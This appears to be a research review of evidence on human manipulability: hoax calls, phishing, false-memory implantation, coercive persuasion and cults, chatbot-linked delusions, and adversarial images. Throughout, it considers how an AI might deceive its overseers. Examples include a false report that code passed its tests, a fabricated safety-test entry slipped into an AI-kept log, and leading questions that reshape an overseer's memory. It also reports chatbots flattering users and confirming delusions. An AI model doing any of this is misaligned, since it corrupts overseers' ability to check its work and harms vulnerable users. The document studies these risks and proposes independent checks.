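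In the best-known case, at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, an assistant manager held an 18-year-old employee in an office for more than three hours. The manager brought in her fiancé to watch the employee, and he followed the caller's instructions and sexually assaulted the employee. He later went to prison. A jury acquitted the man accused of making the call.

These are some of the most extreme known cases of strangers getting people to do things by words alone. They are nearly useless for estimating how often such an attempt works, because nobody counted the managers who hung up, and the caller could try another restaurant whenever a call went badly. Seventy successes would mean that half of all managers could be talked into this if there were 140 calls, but only one in a hundred if there were 7,000.

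Even at the Kentucky restaurant, at least two other employees refused when the caller asked them to take part. One of them, a maintenance worker, told the assistant manager that something was wrong. The assistant manager then phoned her boss, who the caller had claimed was on another line, and learned that the boss had been asleep.

### Deceived about the facts

Most of the people in these tests and records did nothing they would have thought wrong or foolish if the story had been true. Someone who types a password into a fake login page usually wants to keep the account safe. The older adults who answered the caller's questions were trying to protect their benefits. The deceiver changed only what they believed about the situation, and they then acted on aims they already had.

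Phishing tests show that thieves can often get passwords by deception, but not that a message can persuade someone to hand a password knowingly to a thief. The tests are also limited as evidence about near-total control, because a deceiver can only obtain actions for which there is a believable false story, and there may be no such story for many of the things an attacker could want.

The Kentucky case doesn't fit this account entirely. A belief that the caller was a police officer can explain why a manager would begin a search, but it can't make a sexual assault look like police work. Obedience to authority, and the difficulty of stopping after complying with each earlier step, must also have contributed. Long frauds also involve more than a single false belief, because the victim may become deeply attached to a person who doesn't exist.

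An overseer who cares a great deal about safety could still approve unsafe code after reading a convincing but false report that the code had passed its tests. An independent check can protect against this, as when a single phone call ended the hoax in Kentucky, but only if the overseer has a source of information that the AI does not control.

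## Memory experiments: planting false memories by suggestion and doctored evidence

Fraudsters mostly deceive people about the present, such as who is calling or where a link leads. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether they can also deceive people about their own past, by making them remember events that never happened. Their methods are more persistent than those of most persuasion experiments. An interviewer typically talks to the same person two or three times over a few weeks, presses for details, and says that the false story came from the person's family.

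### Accepting, believing and remembering

Someone who hears about a childhood event they don't recall may accept it, believe it or remember it. Accepting it can mean only allowing that it might have happened. Believing it means being confident that it did, and remembering it involves the experience of reliving it. *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (Scoboria, Wade and colleagues, 2016) gives birth as an example of belief without memory, since people believe they were born but don't remember it. People can also picture an event vividly without believing it happened.

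Researchers have to infer whether someone remembers an event from what they say, and people may say "I remember" only to be helpful. Estimates of how often suggestion creates false memories therefore depend heavily on what researchers count as a memory.

### Lost in the mall

The standard method comes from *The Formation of False Memories* (Loftus and Pickrell, 1995). The study recruited 24 people aged 18 to 53, each with a relative who knew about their childhood. The relative described three real events from when the participant was between four and six, leaving out traumatic events and often-told family stories. The relative also said where the family used to shop and who usually went along, and confirmed that the participant had not been lost in a mall around age five.

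Loftus and Pickrell used these details to write a fourth, false story. In every version, the child got lost in a mall or large shop, cried, and was with an elderly woman when the family found the child. Participants received all four stories in a booklet, with the false one always third, and wrote down what they remembered of each. One to two weeks later, a friendly interviewer asked them to recall as much as they could about each event and encouraged them to keep trying at home. After another week or two, the interviewer repeated the interview, then revealed the deception and asked them to guess which story was false.

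Seven of the 24 participants reported remembering at least part of the false event in the booklet. One of them later changed her mind, leaving six (25%) who reported remembering it in both interviews, so nobody new reported remembering it during the interviews. The false memories were also less clear than the true ones. In the second interview, the five people who rated clarity both times gave the false memory an average of 3.6 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for the true ones.

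Loftus and Pickrell claimed only to have shown that such memories are possible, and did not estimate how many people are susceptible. Defence teams, including Harvey Weinstein's, have still cited their study to cast doubt on accusers' memories, according to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025).

### A larger replication and a dispute about counting

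Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the experiment with 123 people in Ireland, after excluding another 63 whose relatives thought they might really have been lost in a shopping centre. This time the interviews seemed to matter, as the share of people the researchers judged to have a false memory rose from 15% in the booklet to 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second. The interviewers had encouraged people to imagine and speculate when they could not recall an event, which may explain the rise.

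Most of these memories were fragments. Only 8% of participants had what the researchers called a full memory, while 27% had a partial one, which required only one remembered element, however minor. One person with a partial memory recalled only that the elderly lady was nice and that it was a relief to see their mother again. The two researchers who coded each transcript often disagreed about whether it showed a full memory, a partial one or none, so a third researcher decided.

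By contrast, when the participants themselves were asked at the end of the second interview, 14% said they remembered the event, and another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. Of the 105 people who had reported no memory in the booklet, nine (about 9%) said at the end that they remembered being lost.

In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin reanalysed the transcripts that Murphy's team had classed as false memories. On average, these participants explicitly recalled fewer than two of the six main details in the false story. 20% of those classed as having a full memory and 58% of those classed as having a partial one did not recall being lost. If these shares apply to all 43 people coded as having a false memory, only about 22 of the 123 participants (18%) recalled being lost.

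Andrews and Brewin also judged that half of the reports could be memories of real events, and concluded that only 4% of participants had developed a false memory. *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025) replies that human memory is reconstructive and argues that false memories matter even if they are uncommon. Scoboria and colleagues had also argued that people build many false memories partly from real experiences. This is a fair point, but changing which shop someone remembers getting lost in is a smaller effect than creating the memory from nothing.

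The table shows how much the result depends on who decides and what they count.

| Who judged | What they counted | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | Full or partial memory | 35% |
| Murphy and colleagues | Full memory only | 8% |
| The participants | "I remember it" | 14% |
| The participants | Remembering or believing it | 66% |
| Andrews and Brewin | False memory on a stricter standard | 4% |

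The difference between 4% and 35% matters a great deal in court, where a jury may have to decide whether a witness is remembering. For judging how far suggestion can influence people, the 66% is at least as important, because people also act on beliefs about events they don't remember. But it was reasonable to believe the story, since small children often get lost in shops and a parent is usually a good source. The experiment also had no control group, so nobody knows how many participants would have believed the same story after one casual remark from their mother.

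### What makes suggestion more effective

To avoid inconsistent definitions, Scoboria and colleagues applied one set of criteria to 423 transcripts from eight earlier studies. They counted a report as a false memory if the person at least moderately accepted that the event had happened, reported some mental imagery, added some detail beyond what the researchers had suggested, and did not deny remembering it. By this standard, 30% of participants had a false memory. Another 23% accepted the event to some degree without remembering it, and 10% described it vividly but said it was not a memory. The remaining 36% neither accepted nor remembered it.

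False memories were more common when the story included personal details, such as the name of a real teacher (40%, compared with 24% without them), and when researchers guided people through imagining the event (37%, compared with 19%). The rate was 46% in studies that used both techniques and did not show a photograph of the event. Researchers had not randomly assigned people to these combinations, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. The 46% rate is also not an upper limit, because the participants were students under fairly mild pressure and the researchers did not search for whatever would work on a particular person who had resisted.

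Plausibility also matters. In one earlier experiment, no participants came to remember having an enema as a child after a sibling suggested it. In *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, Dolan (2026) describes a newer study in which highly plausible events were much more likely to produce false beliefs, but only when the researchers suggested that the event had happened once. People may find it much easier to believe that they have forgotten a single incident than a habit.

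### Doctored photographs

Researchers in New Zealand tested fake visual evidence on 20 young adults. They pasted a childhood picture of each person into a photograph of a hot-air balloon and showed that person the edited photograph with three genuine family photographs. None of them remembered a balloon ride when they first saw the edited photograph. The interviewer then asked them to close their eyes and imagine being back in the basket, and told them to spend a few minutes each night trying to recall the ride.

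By the third interview, one to two weeks after the first, ten of the 20 reported at least a partial memory. One man first said he had "no memory whatsoever" of the ride, but later said what it had cost and that his mother had probably taken the picture from the ground. Yet the ten were, on average, only about 45% confident that the ride had happened, compared with 91% for the real events they remembered.

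The photograph may have contributed less to the false memories than imagining the event did. Scoboria and colleagues cite a later experiment in which a short written description of a balloon ride produced more false memories than a doctored photograph did. Across their eight studies, the false memory rate was 26% with a photograph of the false event and 34% without one. This may be because a photograph fixes what the event looked like and leaves people less freedom to imagine it. These results suggest that more realistic fake evidence is not always more effective, but all of these photographs showed a balloon ride, so the result may not hold for other kinds of fake evidence.

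### Memories of committing a crime

False evidence can also lead innocent people to confess. *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* (Shaw and Porter, 2015) describes a pattern that other researchers found in wrongful conviction cases. An investigator presents supposedly indisputable evidence, and the suspect concludes that they must have forgotten the crime. The suspect then tentatively suggests what they might have done. The investigator pursues this, and the suspect begins to imagine details and mistake them for memories.

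Shaw and Porter tried to produce false memories in 60 Canadian students. The interviewer told half of the students that they had committed a theft or an assault between the ages of 11 and 14 and that it had brought them into contact with the police. The other half were told they had experienced an emotional event that was not a crime, such as a dog attack. The interviewer said the story came from the student's parents and included accurate details, such as the name of a friend from that time. Each student had three interviews of about 40 minutes, a week apart.

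The interviewer used several kinds of pressure. When students could not remember the event, she looked disappointed but sympathetic, and told them that most people can retrieve lost memories if they try hard enough. She left long silences, which people tended to fill with more details. She also guided them through imagining the event and asked them to practise at home every night. The office had a shelf full of books about memory to make her look like an expert.

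Shaw and Porter classed 21 of the 30 students in the crime group (70%) as having false memories. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a reanalysis by Kimberley Wade and colleagues that challenged this figure. Shaw and Porter had not separated memories from beliefs. Students could count as having a false memory if they gave at least ten details and said afterwards that they had believed the event happened, even if the details were speculation.

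Wade's team asked trained judges to recode the transcripts. Using Shaw and Porter's criteria, the judges also classed 70% of the students as having false memories. Using two established schemes that separate memory from belief, they classed only 26% to 30% as having false memories and another 43% as accepting the event or having images of it without remembering it. More than 300 members of the public then read some of the transcripts that Shaw and Porter had counted as memories. These readers had little confidence that the student was remembering anything when the judges had found only belief.

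Shaw replied that memory and belief are hard to tell apart, and that the difference matters little for false confessions, because a suspect who wrongly believes they are guilty may confess whether or not they remember the crime. She also argued that participants are the best judges of whether they are remembering, but agreed that it would have been useful to code beliefs and memories separately as well. Wade's team has the better case about what to call these reports, but Shaw's point about confessions still holds. By either team's count, about 70% of the students came at least some way towards accepting that they had committed a crime.

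This result is one of the more striking in research on influence, but the students were talking to a researcher about something that had supposedly happened years earlier, and none of them faced punishment for agreeing.

### Leading questions from a chatbot

Changing a detail of an event that someone saw is easier than planting a memory of a whole event. Loftus and Pickrell describe earlier experiments in which people watched a staged crime or accident and then read an account containing a false detail, such as a white vehicle instead of a blue one. Many later reported the false detail, and accuracy sometimes fell by 30% or 40%.

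In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot could plant false memories more effectively than a questionnaire. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery. A control group went straight on to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which contained false information. One was about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot.

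Some people answered these questions in an online survey and others in a chat with a scripted "police chatbot". A third group talked to a language-model chatbot instructed to agree with their answers and reinforce them. When someone accepted the false detail about the car, this chatbot told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. The table shows the share of the five false details that people later reported as true.

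| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who used the language-model chatbot got 36.4% of the details wrong, an average of 1.8 out of five per person. Chan and colleagues mistakenly describe this figure as the share of users who were misled. The users were less than half as confident in their false memories as in their true ones.

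The number of false memories in the chatbot group hardly changed over the week, but the chatbot's effect relative to the other groups shrank. The chatbot group's false memory rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than the control group's at first, but only 16.4 points higher a week later, because people who had heard no misleading questions also began to make more mistakes. The gap between the chatbot and survey groups fell from 14.8 points to 7.6.

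The scripted chatbot was not clearly worse than the survey on the same day, so talking to a machine seems to have had little effect by itself. The extra errors probably came from the confirmation and praise, which a human interviewer could also give. The experiment had no human interviewer, so it doesn't show that AI distorts memory more than people do. But the chatbot did distort memory without elaborate fake evidence, using only false premises and repeated agreement.

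### From belief to action

Few of these experiments tested whether people would act on a false memory when something was at stake. Murphy and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to testify in court that each event had happened. Even those who said they remembered the false event averaged only 5.3 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for real events. Many people who go along with a story in an interview might therefore hesitate to act on it.

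The best evidence about behaviour concerns food. Researchers suggest to people that they had a good or bad experience with a particular food as children, then ask what they like and what they intend to eat. Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold (2015) combined eight of these experiments, with 1,369 participants, and found that believing in the event was enough to shift people's intentions. Remembering it as well made no further difference. Avoiding a food is a minor decision, but the finding suggests that a persuader may not need to create a memory to change what someone does.

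### Undoing a false memory

Most people gave up the false memory, or at least doubted it, once they learned of the deception. When Loftus and Pickrell told participants that exactly one of the four stories was false, 19 of the 24 chose the right one. In Murphy's replication, 85% did. These results don't show that people could have spotted the false memory without help, because the researchers had just told them there was one to find. Some identified it by elimination because they were certain of the other three stories.

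False memories can also survive a correction, at least for a while. In an early trial of the method, a 14-year-old called Chris picked one of his real memories as the false one and had trouble believing the truth. Another participant, Becca, phoned her divorced parents to check, and each independently told her that she had never been lost in that mall.

Becca could settle the matter because she had two sources that the researchers did not control. But talking to someone who knows the truth is not always enough. Four of Murphy's participants broke the rules by discussing the false event with their relative during the study, and two still said at the end that they believed it had happened, though what the relatives told them is unknown.

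In most of these experiments, repeated questioning by someone who assumed the event was real made false memories more common. A later interview is likely to help only if the interviewer questions the story.

### Memory and records in oversight

Overseers often have to rely on memory, for example when deciding whether a warning was already there the last time they looked at some code. An AI that asks leading questions and praises the answers could distort such a memory within minutes. Chan's participants couldn't replay the video, but an overseer can usually look at the original output again, and it would be safer to do so before reading the AI's account of what happened.

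Records that the AI controls could also make an overseer doubt their own memory. People in the childhood experiments doubted theirs because they trusted what looked like a family record, in which three true stories made a false one more credible. Similarly, if an AI keeps a project log with 30 accurate entries and one describing a safety test that never took place, an overseer who doesn't remember the test may assume they forgot it.

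The overseer can also make a serious mistake without forming a vivid false memory. Accepting that the test probably happened is enough for them to approve the next step, and people accept false events considerably more often than they remember them. A lie about a check is most likely to work when the check is routine, because routine checks are the most plausible and the easiest to forget.

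## Historical and case evidence: coercive persuasion, cult recruitment and chatbot-related delusions

Prison camps and closed religious groups come closer than any laboratory study to testing how far people can be changed, though nobody ran them as experiments. They have kept people for months or years, with no ethics board to limit the pressure, whereas participants in memory experiments spend a few hours with an interviewer and then go home.

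### Prisoners of the Korean War

The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950 to describe how the Chinese government seemed to make people cooperate. The word caught on during the Korean War, when Chinese captors politically indoctrinated American and other prisoners, and some prisoners signed false confessions or made propaganda broadcasts. After the armistice, prisoners who did not want to go home had 90 days in a neutral compound to reconsider. Twenty-one Americans and one Briton still refused and went to China.

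About 4,400 American prisoners went home, so roughly one survivor in 200 refused to. Even that figure may overstate the number of converts, because some of the 21 had reason to fear prosecution for what they had done in the camps.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners. Lifton also interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through "thought reform" in Chinese prisons and universities, and he saw some of them regularly for more than a year. Schein described how captors in Korea separated prisoners from their leaders, withheld encouraging mail, and used informers so that the men stopped trusting one another. The captors also made prisoners join political discussions, and made trivial demands before larger ones.

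Lifton and Schein distinguished compliance from conversion. Many prisoners did some of what their captors wanted, to get food or avoid punishment, but few became communists. Most of those whose views did change went back to their old ones after release. Lifton and Schein thought confinement and group pressure explained these effects without any secret technique. Schein preferred the term "coercive persuasion" because the prisoners could not leave.

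An adversary may need only compliance, since a false confession is useful propaganda whether or not the prisoner believes it. But these captors controlled whether a prisoner ate, and someone who can only send text has to get compliance without that power.

### MKUltra

The CIA looked for a way to control minds partly because of fear that communist states had found one. Its *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963) describes MKUltra as research on chemical, biological and radiological materials for clandestine use. The programme also funded work on hypnosis, but it was largely a search for drugs, so its results are weak evidence about the effects of words.

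The released record is also less clear than the programme's reputation as a failure suggests. The CIA's inspector general wanted tighter controls and thought some of the testing too risky for the agency, yet credited the programme with "major accomplishments" in research and operations. But by 1972 Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran it, had concluded that the materials and techniques affected individuals too unpredictably to be useful in operations. The CIA destroyed most of the files in 1973, so nobody can check either verdict against the full results.

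No known surviving document describes a dependable way to control a chosen person. MKUltra's lasting contribution was to interrogation. The CIA's 1963 interrogation manual cited MKUltra techniques, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents. Like the methods used in Korea, these techniques were for use on prisoners.

### From workshop guest to church member

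Researchers have counted the failures of cult recruitment as well as the successes, which is unusual in this literature. The best-known counts concern the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954. Its young Western converts, whom the press called "Moonies", often gave up promising careers to sell flowers and hand out leaflets, and married partners Moon had picked for them.

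Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, looks back on a study of more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most who joined left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator's (1984) review of Barker's book on the research reported that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

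The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 workshop guests in the United States at around the same time, and Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers. If one in ten guests joined, Galanter's sample would contain only about ten joiners, so his study is more useful as a check on Barker's figures than as a separate estimate.

The 10% is a share of people who had already volunteered for a workshop, so the share of everyone whom members approached in the street must have been far smaller. Barker found fewer than 150 members in Britain when many people believed there were tens of thousands. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, doubts that membership in the entire West exceeded a few thousand in the late 1970s and 1980s. A church with an irresistible technique would presumably have grown much faster.

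Still, 4% is not a small effect when the outcome is a new religion, a new occupation and possibly an arranged marriage, a far more drastic change than anything in the experiments on political messages. But Barker had no control group of similar people who were turned away from the workshop. Some guests may have wanted a life of religious commitment and would have found another group. Barker thinks the church offered converts something they felt was missing from their lives, or could easily be led to feel was missing, and that its religious teaching attracted many of them.

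Some recruits did not know what they were joining. Church members told Galanter that about half of new American members in the early 1970s had been recruited through deception. The workshops seem to have relied on fairly ordinary but unrelenting pressure. The Spectator's reviewer describes hosts who never left guests alone and constantly complimented them. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), the anthropologist Galanti describes attending a three-day workshop in California under a false identity. She expected brainwashing and did not find it, but was struck by how strongly the subtler methods worked on her.

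### The dispute over brainwashing

In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their jungle settlement in Guyana, most of them by drinking cyanide. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, notes that the community had rehearsed the suicide several times. It is still unclear how many of the dead were willing. Nearly 300 were under 17, and guards shot several people who tried to escape. But at least some adults seem to have killed themselves because Jones told them to, and many people concluded that only mind control could explain it.

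The psychologist Margaret Singer became the best-known defender of a theory of this kind. Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) argued in *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, a draft for the American Psychological Association, that some groups recruit and hold members by manipulation. The methods they listed include cutting people off from family and friends, wearing them down, controlling their information, and making them afraid to leave. (On Mercier's evolutionary account, wearing people down should make them more stubborn rather than more gullible.) They held that well-adjusted people were vulnerable too. They admitted that no reliable data existed for comparing harm in cults with harm in the rest of society, and suggested studying ten to fifteen randomly chosen groups.

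The American Psychological Association (1987) rejected the task force's draft, which the responsible board said lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that "brainwashing" was a sensationalist label that explained nothing. Another, Jeffrey Fisher, thought the task force had a nearly impossible job because the field had no good data and much of the evidence came from self-selected people. In the same memo, the board said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, so its rejection of the draft was not a verdict on the theory.

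Opinion divided partly by discipline. Barker observed that the theory's supporters tended to be psychologists and psychiatrists, while most sociologists rejected it. The sociologist Thomas Robbins, in *Constructing Cultist "Mind Control"*, argues that talk of coercion is a cover for conflict over the threat that new movements pose to established norms and institutions. This may explain why the accusation spread, but it doesn't show that the accusation was false. Introvigne (2022), in *Brainwashing*, reports that most scholars of religion now regard the theory as pseudoscience, though Introvigne's own research centre has been a party to the dispute.

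The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a narrower version. In *Exit Cost Analysis*, he used brainwashing to help explain why members find it hard to leave cults, and rejected the idea that it explains everything cults do. In his account, brainwashing leaves a person terrified of losing the group, which makes leaving harder than an outsider would expect. Barker's figures do not refute this, because the people who left within two years may never have reached that state.

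Dick Anthony, a psychologist and one of the theory's most persistent critics, asked how anyone could measure the feeling of being trapped. He thought Zablocki should at least show that people find it harder to leave totalistic groups than other groups they are equally committed to. In reply, Zablocki (2005) divided Anthony's critique into 98 propositions and concluded that none was at once relevant, factually correct and in conflict with the theory.

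That tally did not settle much. Zablocki accepted that nobody can observe exit costs directly, and inferred them from the panic members show at the prospect of separation. But people may also panic at losing a marriage or a career, so the comparison Anthony asked for still seems necessary. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing*, a later review of these exchanges, found that the two sides had not agreed whether "brainwashing" means a psychological condition or a social programme.

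### How self-selection affects both sides

Defenders of the theory relied heavily on the accounts of former members, especially those who had been through "deprogramming", in which people hired by a convert's family seized the convert and held them until they renounced the group. Barker's review found that deprogrammed members gave much harsher accounts than members who had left on their own. This is to be expected, since deprogramming was itself an attempt at coercive persuasion.

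The mix of people in a survey can therefore determine its result. When Conway, Siegelman and Coggins surveyed 426 former cult members, 70% had been through deprogramming and 44% came from the Unification Church. In Langone's survey of 301 former members, the shares were 13% and 5%.

The critics' evidence also had selection problems, because workshop guests had chosen to come and only members who had stayed were available for interview. Barker reduced the problem with members by getting a full list of those in Britain and interviewing a random sample, but could do little about the guests having chosen to come.

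Counting the people who left also cannot show why the others stayed. If the church's methods were irresistible to 4% of guests and had no effect on anyone else, 4% would be members after two years. The same would be true if the methods did nothing and 4% of guests had come looking for this kind of life. Barker's conclusion that the techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible" is right for the great majority of guests, but it does not settle how much choice the remaining few had. Barker has never claimed that they joined free of all outside influence.

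### Delusions in people who use chatbots

Chatbot users live at home and can stop whenever they like, so they are under much less pressure than prisoners or commune members. Yet clinicians have described some users who developed bizarre beliefs, or became more convinced of them, during long conversations. If the chatbot caused this, text alone can sometimes contribute to a profound change in belief.

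*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had delusions of grandeur and hallucinations when her parents took her to hospital. They had found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she had gone a week without sleep, and had cold symptoms, a mild fever and bouts of confusion, so a physical illness may have contributed. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties in a manic episode that his doctors attributed to drugs. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

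Collections of such reports need careful reading. The numbered list of cases in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* includes an expert commentary (number 21) and a literature review (number 22). Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, treat "AI-induced psychosis" as a working label rather than an established diagnosis.

A hospital's full records give a better idea of how common these cases are. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had apparently worsened through chatbot use. In 18 of the 28, the raters judged that the chatbot had amplified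 existing symptoms. In three, it seemed to have triggered new symptoms in someone previously healthy.

These are probably undercounts, since a case appears only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. The 0.013% is also not a risk per user, because the researchers did not know how many of the patients used chatbots.

### Small shares of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the two groups. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* sets the first figure beside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed. With that many users, the percentages imply about 560,000 people a week with possible signs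 of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of unusually strong attachment.

The true numbers could be much lower. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones. If 0.02% of users were in such a state, a detector that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else would flag about 0.07% of users, and about 70% of those flags would be false.

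Neither figure measures harm done by ChatGPT. Roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, and many of them presumably use chatbots, so some users would show signs of psychosis even if the software had no effect.

Suppose chatbots pushed one user in 100,000 into a delusion they would otherwise have avoided. With 800 million users, that would be 8,000 people, which is a serious public health problem. But if everyone were equally at risk, someone who wanted this to happen to one particular user would have a 0.001% chance of success.

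### What users and chatbots say to each other

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The models classified 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind.

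Around 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. In another 0.018% of conversations, users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not fit their values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted.

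Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds, because people who later regret something seldom come back to tell the chatbot. The rates could also be too high, because a transcript may not show whether the user already held the belief. The classifier's accuracy is hard to judge as well. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

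In the conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorting reality, Claude seldom invented false information. More often, a user suggested a belief, such as that colleagues were spying on them or that they were a prophet, and asked for confirmation. Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on its answer. The beliefs could become very strange this way, but the user had chosen their direction. Implanting a particular belief in someone would be harder.

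In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion also got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A developer who trained a model on such ratings could therefore unintentionally reward it for confirming delusions. This is a real case of human approval favouring the wrong output, although the person approving is also the one being misled.

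### Why cause and prior vulnerability are hard to separate

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability combines with the chatbot's tendency to flatter and to make things up. This is plausible and fits most of the evidence, but the same evidence also fits a smaller role for the chatbot. Someone becoming manic may stay up all night sending messages because of the mania, in which case the thousands of messages in a log would be a symptom of the illness as well as a possible cause.

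It is hard to tell from the Vanderbilt records whether chatbots make healthy people ill. For 17 of the 28 patients, this was their first episode of psychosis. But 25 of the 28 had already taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital, so at least five of the 17 had been in hospital for some other mental illness. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI with no record of having used a chatbot, which suggests that some delusions would have featured AI even without chatbot use.

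Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that became notorious for flattery. That period makes up a little over half of the study, so about 16 cases would fall in it if they were spread evenly. The excess might be due to GPT-4o, or to more people using chatbots and more clinicians asking about them. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish the cause, and call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs.

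Sharma and colleagues also found that distorted beliefs and regretted actions were more common among users who seemed vulnerable, dependent on Claude or strongly attached to it. These users may be easier to influence, or they may tell a chatbot more about their lives and so leave more evidence.

### Profound change without a choice of target

The cases here are strong evidence that other people can drastically change a person's beliefs and life. The change usually took weeks or longer and tended to happen to people who were isolated, dependent on the persuader or already unwell. Chatbots make some of these conditions easier to create because they can talk to a lonely person every night for months, much as fraudsters already do by text.

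But nobody in these cases picked a healthy person with friends and a job, decided what that person should believe, and reliably made them believe it. Cult recruiters kept only the people who responded. The Chinese captors could not choose their prisoners, and they failed to convert most of them despite having almost complete power over them.

An overseer who works with the same AI every day for a year would meet at least two of the conditions, time with the AI and some dependence on it. Isolation is the condition an employer can most easily prevent, by having overseers regularly discuss the AI's work with colleagues who have not been talking to it.

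## Experiments that search for inputs to steer a particular person

Interrogators and cult recruiters refined their methods by trial and error. Researchers can search far more thoroughly for inputs that fool a computer program, and their success is one of the main reasons to suspect that people have similar weaknesses.

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the colour values of a picture's pixels and gives a probability for each possible label. To make an adversarial example, an attacker calculates how a small change to each value would affect the probability of a chosen wrong label. The attacker then adjusts all the values slightly to raise that probability, and repeats this while keeping every change below a set limit. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives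 the example of a network that correctly labels an elephant but, after such changes, confidently labels it a clock. A person still sees an elephant, perhaps with some faint noise.

The changes can be tiny because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If changing each value raises the network's score for "clock" by one ten-thousandth of a point, together the changes raise it by almost 20 points. Random noise of the same size would do very little, because most of the changes would cancel out.

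Nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a human brain, so an attacker would need a model similar enough to people that what works on the model also works on them. This is plausible because an adversarial example made for one network often fools others with a different design.

### Images made for machines

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether such images also affect people. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, altered so that networks would classify, for example, one as a cat and the other as a truck. Participants had unlimited time to decide which version looked more like a cat. When no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, they chose the version the alterations favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the images chose that version 85.3% of the time. With larger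 changes included, people averaged about 56%.

The effect is real but very small. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), two of the researchers, report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people still saw the original object clearly and usually felt their choice was arbitrary.

Forcing people to choose can exaggerate how far they agree with machines. In an earlier study, a network had classified a bright orange curve as a volcano. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports a test in which people could also choose similarly shaped objects, such as a lighter or a table lamp, and argues that the agreement is weak and depends on details such as the choices offered. The cat-and-truck experiment is less open to this objection because people gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on which object the researchers asked about.

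Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced a much larger effect with a better stand-in for human vision. They used networks trained on altered images to resist adversarial examples, which also makes them respond more like human vision. People saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animals. At the largest change in the main tests, they chose the animal the researchers intended 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same overall size made with an ordinary network had almost no such effect.

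These changes were also much larger than the smallest ones in the cat-and-truck experiment. The hardened networks seem to have added visible features of the new animal to the picture, so people may have been reporting fairly accurately what it now showed. One study produced a subtle change with a weak effect, and the other produced an obvious change with a strong effect. Neither produced a subtle change with a strong effect, which is what makes adversarial examples striking in machines.

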